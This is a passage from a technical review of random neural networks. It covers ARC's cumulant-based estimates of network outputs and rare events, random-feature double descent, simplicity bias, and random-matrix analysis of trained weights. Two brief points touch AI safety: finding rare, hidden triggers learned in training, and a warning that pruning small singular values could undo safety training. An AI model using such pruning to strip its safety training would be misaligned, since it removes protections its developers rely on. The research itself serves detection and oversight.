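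The theorem does not show how wide a network must be for the method to have an advantage, because it leaves out constants that depend on the depth. It also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to general activation functions, but for now the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues ran each test network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion, to get accurate reference values. In ReLU networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same error with less than 1% of the operations. Tests with tanh and with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, gave similar results. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, reduced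 the error of plain sampling by at most about a factor of ten.

The advantage shrank with depth. The factorized versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, they were worse than sampling at K = 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the method still beat sampling with two hidden layers but generally did less well, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it is often worse than sampling. A small share of the operations, which ran in slow Python code, took up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to fix this.

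### Estimating rare events

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if z is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability that z exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to third order, which took about as much compute as running the network 5,695 times.

Sampling fails when the probability is far below 1/N, where N is the number of runs. If the probability is 1/(100N), N runs produce an example only about 1% of the time, and when they do, the estimate is at least 100 times too high. The root mean squared error is ten times the true probability, so guessing zero would be more accurate.

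Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative down to nearly one in 57 million. The second-best method estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant of z by sampling, then used the same Hermite formulas for the last step. This suggests that cumulant propagation estimates the third cumulant more accurately than sampling does.

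This is a favourable test because the rare event lies in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution and the method starts from a Gaussian. A hidden trigger learned in training could be much harder to find. In earlier experiments on small trained language models, Hilton and a colleague estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A method that used the models' internal activations beat plain sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the event did better still.

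### Training on the estimate

The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can minimize it directly. In principle, this could train a network to avoid a rare disaster that never occurs in its training examples.

Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Training on the estimated loss worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with the same computation per step. One possible reason is that the smaller network stopped being random once training began. Another is that the estimate's errors are systematic, so they do not average out over many steps as sampling errors do.

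### Deeper networks and a public contest

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most of order (L/n)ᴷ. If so, the ratio of depth to width would control the error, as it does for the finite-width effects described earlier. The error from sampling, by contrast, does not increase with depth.

In mid-2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better methods of any kind, including sampling. The first main phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, so L/n was 1/8, compared with 1/64 in the four-layer tests. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

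*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. This is partly because these networks start at the edge of chaos, where an error in one layer's means passes to the next at about the same size, so the errors of all 32 layers accumulate.

For the second phase, the organizers chose a width of 1,024 and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive, which brought L/n back to 1/64. In September, the contestant 504aldo reported a score about 200 times better than sampling in *Everything we tried*. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and any share below a set minimum counts as that minimum. The original third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so the contestant compressed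 the contributions of earlier layers. Using one extra number per layer in place of most of the fourth-order information also halved the error, though nobody has explained why.

These figures come from the contestant, and the leading entries were more accurate and used even less computation. The results show progress on wide random networks of moderate depth. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

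### Why trained networks need advice

The method relies on activations being nearly Gaussian and on low-order cumulants capturing any departures. Training can create dependence that appears only in cumulants of much higher order. Suppose 20 neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and their product is always 1. Any 19 of them are independent, so the joint cumulants of fewer than 20 of these neurons are all zero. An estimator that stops at third order would treat all 20 as independent. Tracking every 20th-order cumulant is infeasible because a wide layer of n neurons has about n²⁰/20! of them.

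ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" that identifies the few higher-order cumulants that matter, and updating this advice after every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. The advice might be a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw, though ARC doubts this would work exactly as stated.

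The advice may have to come from watching the network train. An ARC researcher points out that most cryptographers believe it is possible to disguise a program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could disguise a network's weights in the same way, examining the finished weights would not be enough to find the advice.

ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights and the first-layer weights stay random. The advice would list coefficients of the network's Hermite expansion, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. But the mean is an infinite sum over combinations of them, and in 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to approximate it. In June 2026, the same researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial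 case of finding and using structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano, a co-author of the May paper who now leads ARC, put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Christiano thinks it very likely that the behaviour of neural networks has good explanations, but gives less than even odds to the riskier assumption that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the networks. If the approach fails, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

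## Can random weights explain why networks generalize?

A network generalizes if it does well on examples outside its training set. Large networks can fit images with random labels, which requires pure memorization, so they are large enough to memorize correctly labelled images too. Yet when trained on correct labels, they usually classify new images well, often with many more parameters than training examples, where classical statistical theory implies they should do badly.

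Random-feature regression offers one explanation. It leaves the hidden layers at their random weights and fits only the output layer, and adding parameters can lower the error on new examples even after the model fits its training set perfectly. Other researchers claim that random weights tend to produce simple functions, so a network that fits the data has probably learned a simple rule.

### Why the test error peaks

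Suppose a model has p features and n training examples. The features are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². The eigenvalues λ of the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ/n show how much the training examples vary along each direction in feature space. To estimate the weight along a direction, least squares divides by λ, so the noise gives that weight an error of variance σ²/(nλ). Over all p directions, noise therefore adds a test error of

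σ² · (p/n) · (average of 1/λ).

A few tiny eigenvalues can dominate the average inverse eigenvalue. When there are fewer features (p) than examples (n), the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an average of 1/(1 − γ), where γ = p/n. Noise with variance σ² then adds an error of σ²γ/(1 − γ).

With more features than examples, infinitely many weight settings fit the training set perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is zero along every direction where the training examples do not vary. The added error is then σ²/(γ − 1). For 1,000 examples, the formulas give:

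| Features | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.086 | 1σ² |
| 900 | 0.0026 | 9σ² |
| 990 | 0.000025 | 99σ² |
| 1,010 | 0.000025 | 100σ² |
| 1,100 | 0.0024 | 10σ² |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 1σ² |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 0.11σ² |

With 1,000 features, only one setting of the weights fits all the noisy labels, and its weights are usually enormous. With 10,000 features, many settings fit, and the smallest has modest weights. A small model also makes errors because it is too simple, and these shrink as it grows. As features are added, test error therefore falls, rises to a peak and falls again, which is why researchers call the pattern double descent.

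A ridge penalty on the squared weights limits the damage from small eigenvalues. In *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for a wide class of frozen features, in which noise adds σ²α/(1 − α) to the test error. With 1,000 Gaussian features and 1,000 training examples, this term is about 4.5σ² for a penalty of 0.01 and about 1.1σ² for a penalty of 0.1. When the penalty is tiny and the features span fewer directions than the number of training examples, n, α is the number of those directions divided by n. This explains why they found no error peak in linear echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights. The features of these networks mostly record recent inputs, so adding neurons adds few directions and α barely rises.

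### Features from a nonlinear layer

In the Gaussian model, having many more features than examples is still a bad idea. If every feature contributes equally to the signal, the smallest-weight solution with p features and n examples recovers only n/p of the signal on average, so the total error is usually lowest before the peak. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved a model closer to a real network. Its features are the activations f(Wx) of a random layer, so their number can grow without changing the inputs or the target. In this model, the test error keeps falling after the peak and is lowest when there are far more features than examples.

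The peak appears even when the labels contain no noise. When the target is linear, the nonlinear part of the features acts like noise (the Gaussian equivalence described earlier), and small eigenvalues amplify it in the same way.

In very wide layers, the same nonlinear part helps. If we divide the Gram matrix across data points by the number of features, the nonlinear part adds about η − ζ to every eigenvalue, or 0.09 for the ReLU. This works like a ridge penalty, and Mei and Montanari call it self-induced regularization. An additional penalty helps only if the labels are noisy enough. Choosing the best penalty for each number of features removes the peak.

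Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021), in *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, found the same curve when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits the output weights. In their analysis, the variance peaks but the bias falls steadily, whereas Mei and Montanari found a peak in both. The results probably differ because Mei and Montanari define variance differently, counting only label noise towards it.

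Experimenters have seen double descent in trained neural networks too, with the peak near the size at which a model first fits its training data, as random-feature theory predicts. But random forests, which are collections of decision trees, show the same kind of curve, so this match is weak evidence that trained networks behave like random features. The theory also explains why extra parameters need not hurt, but that doesn't explain why a network predicts well. Random features learn only the linear part of a target if the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension.

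The optimizer matters even here. If gradient descent started from large random output weights, it would leave their components unchanged along every direction in which the training examples do not vary, and those components would add errors on new examples.

More recent work extends the result to other models. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) shows that the peak persists when the assumed probability model is partly wrong, and *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) applies the theory to models with quantum features. However, *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) points out that some settings show no double descent.

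### Counting the functions of random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights for a small ReLU network up to ten billion times and counted the functions they produced. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a yes-or-no output. Its 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express nearly all of them.

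The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one should appear about once in 89 draws. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The most common 2⁶⁴ functions, about one in 2 × 10¹⁹ of the total, have half of the probability if the 1/(88.7r) law holds over the whole range. The other half is spread over functions that are each extremely rare.

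All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a general bound on maps from random inputs to outputs,

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where P is the probability of an output, K is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound doesn't prove that a network favours any function. It implies that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones must be simple. Simplicity helps only if the target is simple too, and the same network generalized poorly when they trained it on complex targets.

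### Which networks favour simple functions?

The bias depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated random two-input networks on a grid of points and treated each network's outputs as a grey-scale image. They measured complexity mainly by the proportion of high frequencies in the image, meaning rapid changes between nearby points. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compression, gave closely correlated results.

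Random ReLU networks produced smooth images at every depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, image complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. This fits the theory of signal propagation, in which larger weights make a tanh network chaotic but only rescale the output of a ReLU network without biases. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also found that moving towards the chaotic phase weakens the bias towards simple functions and harms generalization. The 2023 paper shares some authors with the 2018 study.

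Teney and colleagues also found that skip connections made the functions computed by randomly weighted networks simpler, multiplying activations together made them more complex, and width had no effect. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size. They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they judged it practically useless.

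The complexity of the functions an architecture produced with random weights was strongly correlated with the complexity of its functions after training. Unusual architectures that favour complex functions did better on some tasks that require them, such as modular arithmetic, so a bias towards simplicity is not always an advantage.

### From random draws to trained networks

A trained network is very different from a typical random draw of weights, but it could still resemble a typical draw among those that fit its training data. Discarding every draw that makes a training error doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining functions, so a simple function that fits is still far more likely than a complex one that fits.

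To see how this leads to generalization, suppose random weights produce the correct rule with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A function that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. So on average, at most that fraction of all weight settings fits the examples but is wrong on at least 10% of inputs. The correct rule always fits, so at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all settings fit, and on average fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of those are this inaccurate. With only 500 examples, the argument gives no guarantee, because 0.9⁵⁰⁰ is larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For a complex rule with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the argument would require over 65,000 examples.

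To extend this argument from random sampling to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks nearly uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Under this assumption, they derived upper bounds on the error of networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two groups. For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, while the measured errors were 2.3% and 32.0%. The bounds were in the correct order but loose, and the one for CIFAR-10 was close to the 50% error expected from guessing.

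Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times from different random starts. They defined each trained network's function as its answers on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They compared how often training found each function with how often it would appear among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data.

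The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under both methods. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues could not sample networks that fit 10,000 images, because such draws are too rare, so they instead used the Gaussian distribution of outputs that a random network has at infinite width. The experiment therefore compares a trained network of finite width with an approximation to random sampling.

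### Guess and check

When there are very few training examples, researchers can draw weights at random until they find a network that fits them. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this method, called guess and check, along with other optimizers that do not use gradients. The resulting networks did about as well on test images as those trained by SGD. The paper's explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that weight settings that fit the training data and generalize well take up much more volume than those that fit but generalize poorly.

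Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this comparison between guess and check and SGD had put SGD at a disadvantage. SGD's starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, were so large that the loss was almost zero as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, and SGD then nearly stopped changing the weights. With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, guess and check reached 82.8% test accuracy, while SGD reached 83.6% from the large weights and 96.3% from He initialization. Smaller weights did not help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of their ReLU networks does not change which class the network picks.

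In another test, Peleg and Hein ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. If SGD picked at random among the settings that fit, we would not expect this improvement. Wider networks generalized better with SGD but not with guess and check. Adding layers tended to worsen generalization with both methods, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture.

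These experiments used at most 32 training images, because the cost of guessing grows exponentially. A network that guesses between two labels fits n images with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 images in ten classes by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through weight space and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. The strength of the correction needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how many weight settings each one contains. The method took up to 645 hours per run, and they used it only on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. For their smallest network, the test accuracies were:

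| Training images | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap on MNIST shrank from 30 points to 13.5, and it shrank in most of the other comparisons too. For a deeper network on MNIST, however, it grew again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those from larger data sets.

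The accuracy gap on MNIST is weaker evidence for this than it seems, since accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The two larger architectures showed the same pattern, so whether the optimizer becomes less important depends on the data set and on how one measures its advantage.

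In some simulations, randomly sampled networks generalize better than trained ones. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that typical networks among those that fit the training data had much higher test accuracy than trained ones. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yang and others in which typical networks often did as well as or better than carefully optimized ones, although in one case the advantage disappeared in wide networks.

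### Theorems about width

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. With linear, tanh or sine activations, guess and check gets worse as the layers widen, until it does no better than a random network chosen without using the measurements. In the linear case, this follows from the central limit theorem. Each entry of the network's matrix is a sum of many random terms, so in a very wide network the entries are nearly independent, and knowing some of them gives almost no information about the rest.

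Depth has the opposite effect in linear networks. As these networks deepen, a few singular values dominate the product of the weight matrices, so the product approaches a matrix of low rank. The same happens to the Jacobians of deep Gaussian networks. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalization as linear networks deepen, if each draw is rescaled to a standard size. In their experiments, gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth tested.

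ReLU networks have a better guarantee. Madhow and Wang (*Deep lifts*, 2026) considered a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from those that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the correct rule, the error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network can contain the small one if the weights leading from its spare neurons into the small network are close to zero. Only about wWD weights have to meet this condition, and the many weights among the spare neurons can vary freely.

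For example, suppose the small network has width 10 and depth 2, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10. The large network has about nine million weights, but wdWD is only 200,000, so the guarantee begins to apply at around 200,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee weakens in proportion to W, so for a fixed number of examples it does not cover extremely wide networks and does not conflict with the result for matrices.

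Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong, even though the network must fit them. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of order Wε for large enough n. At width 1,000, the bound is therefore useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

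## Do the weights of trained networks still look random?

Training may leave much of each weight matrix unchanged from its random initialization. To find out which parts have changed, researchers take a random matrix as the null hypothesis. They compare the trained weight matrix with what random matrix theory predicts for a random one, and interpret any deviation as a sign of learning. The method needs no training data, so researchers can use it on models whose developers release only the weights.

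### How strong must a signal be to show?

Suppose that training adds a single pattern to a symmetric N × N matrix of noise, X. If the entries of X have variance 1/N, its eigenvalues follow the semicircle law and end at 2. The pattern is θuuᵀ, where u is a vector of length one and θ is the pattern's strength. Any eigenvalue z of the sum that lies outside the bulk must satisfy

1 = θ · uᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹u.

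If u has no special relation to X, the right-hand side is close to θG(z), where G(z) is again the average of 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of X. So G(z) must equal 1/θ. For the semicircle, G + 1/G = z, which gives

z = θ + 1/θ.

But outside the bulk G is at most 1, its value at the edge, so a solution exists only if θ exceeds 1. A pattern of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5. A pattern of strength 0.8 would need G = 1.25, which never occurs, so the largest eigenvalue stays at 2.

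*The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) proved this for a wide class of noise matrices and found the same threshold for the eigenvectors. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between u and the outlier's eigenvector is 1 − 1/θ², or 0.75 when θ = 2. Below it, the overlap tends to zero, so the top eigenvector holds no information about the pattern.

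The spectrum can reveal a pattern that is much smaller than the noise in each entry. If N is 1,000 and u is spread evenly over its coordinates, the pattern of strength 2 changes each entry by only 0.002, while the noise has a typical size of 0.03. The weaker pattern doesn't show up in the spectrum, but someone who already knows u can multiply the matrix by u on both sides and recover the pattern's strength of 0.8, with a random error of about 0.04. An input that points along u brings out the pattern in the same way, so a network can use a pattern that isn't visible in its spectrum.

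The same formulas hold for the singular values of a square weight matrix, and similar ones hold for rectangular matrices. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) checked the rectangular version by adding patterns of strength 2 and 3 to random matrices as large as 500 × 1,000. The measured overlaps were within 0.001 of the predictions, even for 100 × 200 matrices. However, the formulas assume that the rest of the matrix is noise unrelated to the pattern, and training does not guarantee this.

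### What trained image classifiers look like

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied the null hypothesis to image classifiers. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and downloaded AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, three larger networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They ran several tests:

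- **Density.** In a trained layer with 512 neurons, most singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve with slightly different parameters. Some larger ones lay beyond its edge.
- **Gaps between neighbours.** The gaps should follow the curve that Wigner proposed for nuclear energy levels. In 22 layers from eight networks, a standard test never rejected this curve at the 5% level.
- **Counts over longer stretches.** Take a stretch of the spectrum that holds ten singular values on average. If the values fell independently, the variance of the count would be 10, but for a random matrix it is only about 0.9. The trained layers stayed close to the random-matrix prediction.
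- **Singular vectors.** The entries of a random matrix's singular vectors look like independent Gaussian numbers. Most vectors from the trained layers did too, but those that belong to the largest singular values did not.

Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of the singular values remain random and that the learned information is mostly in the few largest ones and their vectors. Because of universality, the tests on gaps and counts support this only weakly. The test on singular vectors is stronger evidence because it shows a difference between the bulk and the outliers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) adds evidence from removing parts of a network. Setting the smallest 20% of the singular values to zero in three layers of a similar CIFAR-10 network had a negligible effect on test accuracy.

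The number of singular values that count as outliers depends on the task. In one layer of a network, Nishikawa and colleagues found 20 outliers out of 512 after training on MNIST and 95 after training on CIFAR-10, which is harder. The number also depends on how the bulk is fitted. A second standard method gave 17 for MNIST and 112 for CIFAR-10. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the outlier threshold as approximate because trained weights are not random Gaussian numbers.

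### The perfect student of a random teacher

A layer can pass every test for randomness and still have learned a great deal. Thamm and colleagues illustrate this with two networks of the same architecture. A teacher network with random weights labels the training examples, and a student network learns from those labels so well that it ends up with the teacher's weights. The student's weights then look perfectly random, even though it learned all of them from the labels.

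The null hypothesis is therefore useful only if the task leaves a recognizable structure in the weights. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification does, because the network learns a rule that takes the form of a low-rank pattern on top of the initial noise. They leave open how far this holds for other tasks.

In a less artificial example, Thamm and colleagues trained a network in the lazy regime, and its weights passed all the tests for randomness. Yet resetting one layer to its initial weights lowered the test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%.

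### Transformers and their small singular values

Staats and colleagues extended the tests to three language models, BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Besides the query, key and value matrices, each transformer block has an attention-output matrix, which processes the result of attention. Its feedforward part has an up-projection matrix, which expands the width, and a down-projection matrix, which reduces it.

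In all three models, query matrices had large outliers, while the attention-output matrices stayed closest to the Marchenko–Pastur law. In Pythia, later blocks had more large singular values than early ones.

To check whether the outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's singular vectors with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In one of BERT's up-projection matrices, the outliers' singular vectors had overlaps above 0.5 with one of these directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best overlap for a random vector is about 0.12. Singular vectors from the bulk had much smaller overlaps than those of the outliers.

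Some of these outliers lay below the bulk. With the usual scaling, the singular values of a random matrix that expands the width fourfold run from 0.5 to 1.5, as in the earlier example with 1,000 rows and 250 columns, so a value well below 0.5 means that training has suppressed a direction. In a square matrix, the random singular values already reach down to zero, so no outlier can lie below them.

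Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of each Pythia weight matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth made predictions substantially worse for every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projection matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, though a few of their singular values still mattered. In the query, key and value matrices, many smaller singular values contributed too, so a direction can be useful even if its singular value lies inside the bulk.

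Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether small singular values matter. In a last experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further, to answer yes-or-no questions, and removed a tenth of the singular values either before or after this training. Removing the smallest tenth beforehand made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. They concluded that fine-tuning stores much of its information in these small values. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because a network that loses singular values before fine-tuning may repair the damage during it. They also warned that compressing a model by removing small singular values could undo its safety training, but they did not test safety training itself.

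### Do the spectra have heavy tails?

Thamm and colleagues described a random bulk with a few outliers. Martin and Mahoney (2018) had argued earlier, in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, that this description fits only small or old networks. For example, they retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, on MNIST. In one of its layers, the eigenvalues of WᵀW formed a bulk that ended near 3.5, with a few outliers up to about 25. But in AlexNet, the bulk had no visible edge and faded into a long tail. Martin and Mahoney fitted this tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues λ is proportional to λ^(−α). When α is 2, doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

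Random matrices with independent entries have heavy-tailed spectra if the entries come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that a few are very large. Martin and Mahoney use such matrices as a model, but they attribute the heavy tails in trained networks' spectra to correlations that training creates between weights at every scale, rather than to a few very large weights. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares several mechanisms that could produce such spectra, including some that don't need heavy-tailed entries.

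In their theory, called heavy-tailed self-regularization, spectra start out random-like, develop outliers as training imposes more structure, and finally become heavy-tailed. Martin and Mahoney produced all of these phases in a small version of AlexNet by reducing the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, from 500 to 2. Test accuracy rose as the batch size fell. Later work used α and related measures to predict which published models perform better, without any training or test data. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these predictions worked well for image models when the comparison was within a group of related models.

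Thamm and colleagues disputed the power laws. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, so its slope should be the same throughout the tail. In most layers, they found no range over which the local slope was constant. In one layer of VGG19, the slope was about 1 for intermediate values but about 2 for the largest ones. They also ran significance tests on eight layers and rejected a power law in six. Nishikawa and colleagues later rejected a power law for the fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10.

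For the three fully connected layers of AlexNet, Thamm and colleagues report the same power-law exponents as Martin and Mahoney (2.29, 2.25 and 3.02). But they also tested how often data from a true power law would fit as badly as the measured eigenvalues do. This happened 0.04% of the time for each of the first two layers and 99.9% of the time for the third, so the test rejects a power law for the first two layers only. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) suggests that one group of critics missed the power laws because it did not fit the exponent and the starting point of the tail together. This is unlikely to explain the rejections for AlexNet, because the fits there gave the same exponents as Martin and Mahoney's.

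Martin and Mahoney wrote that the fitting method works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. Martin and Hinrichs report exponents between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained networks, so some of these estimates may be unreliable.

Thamm and colleagues regard α as a rough description of a spectrum rather than a real property of its tail. Even if they are right, α could still predict accuracy, since a summary number can be useful even when the fitted curve matches the spectrum poorly. The criticism matters more for claims that a particular value of α is special.

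### Is there an ideal exponent?

In their "semi-empirical theory of learning" (SETOL), Martin and Hinrichs propose that a layer with α = 2 has learned as much as it can without overfitting, and that a value below 2 is a sign of overfitting. They start from a model from physics in which a student network learns from a teacher network, and insert the layer's measured spectrum into it. This led them to a second condition for ideal learning, that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1.

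In experiments on a three-layer network and on large pretrained models, the two conditions agreed well. This gives some support to the value 2 for the exponent α, because the second condition doesn't involve α. But the second condition depends on the matrix's scale. Doubling every weight multiplies each eigenvalue by 4, which changes the product but leaves α the same.

Other researchers use the theory without assuming an ideal value of α. *HTMuon* (2026), which applies it to optimizer design, associates a smaller α with better training.

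Wilson and colleagues write that the earlier metrics "lack a rigorous statistical justification", and they derived a measure that does not need a power law. It estimates how probable the training data are under the features that the network has learned, averaged over random output weights. Under their assumptions, one can compute it from the last layer's weights alone. With its one free parameter at the best value, it equals a constant plus

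½ ln(A/G),

where A is the ordinary average of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. Lower is better, so a very uneven spectrum counts against a network. When Wilson and colleagues applied the theory to a family of heavy-tailed spectra, they accordingly found a best degree of heaviness, and not that heavier is always better.

The measure correlated strongly with test accuracy for ImageNet classifiers and for the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. The theory explains the result less well for language models because it assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that large language models often do not.

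### Detecting overfitting from shuffled weights

In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) compared trained weight matrices with copies whose entries they had randomly shuffled. They fitted a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to the spectrum of each shuffled matrix and counted the outliers, which they call correlation traps.

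They tested this on networks that show grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted its training data, then suddenly rises. When they kept training for much longer, test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. In the first layer of a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, they found no traps before grokking or at the peak of test accuracy, but nine after test accuracy had fallen. Traps also appeared in two small transformers during the same late decline. The period before grokking is a useful control because it also combines high training accuracy with low test accuracy.

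Shuffling destroys any relationship between the weights' positions, so whatever survives must come from their values alone. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) attributes the outliers that survive to a few abnormally large weights. The very largest weights explain only some of them. When Prakash and Martin set the largest weights to zero, one for each outlier, the average number of outliers fell from 38 to 23.

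Removing the traps helped the network recover. Prakash and Martin continued training a network that had fallen to 50.3% test accuracy. It reached 64.5% when they removed traps during this training, 58.9% when they removed the largest weights instead, and 50.8% when they did neither. Removing the largest weights, which requires no random matrix theory, therefore produced more than half of the improvement that removing traps did.

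Not every trap is harmful, and some support correct predictions. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models that OpenAI released with open weights. They have not tested whether these traps affect performance. The number of traps alone does not show that the models are overfitted.

### Pruning

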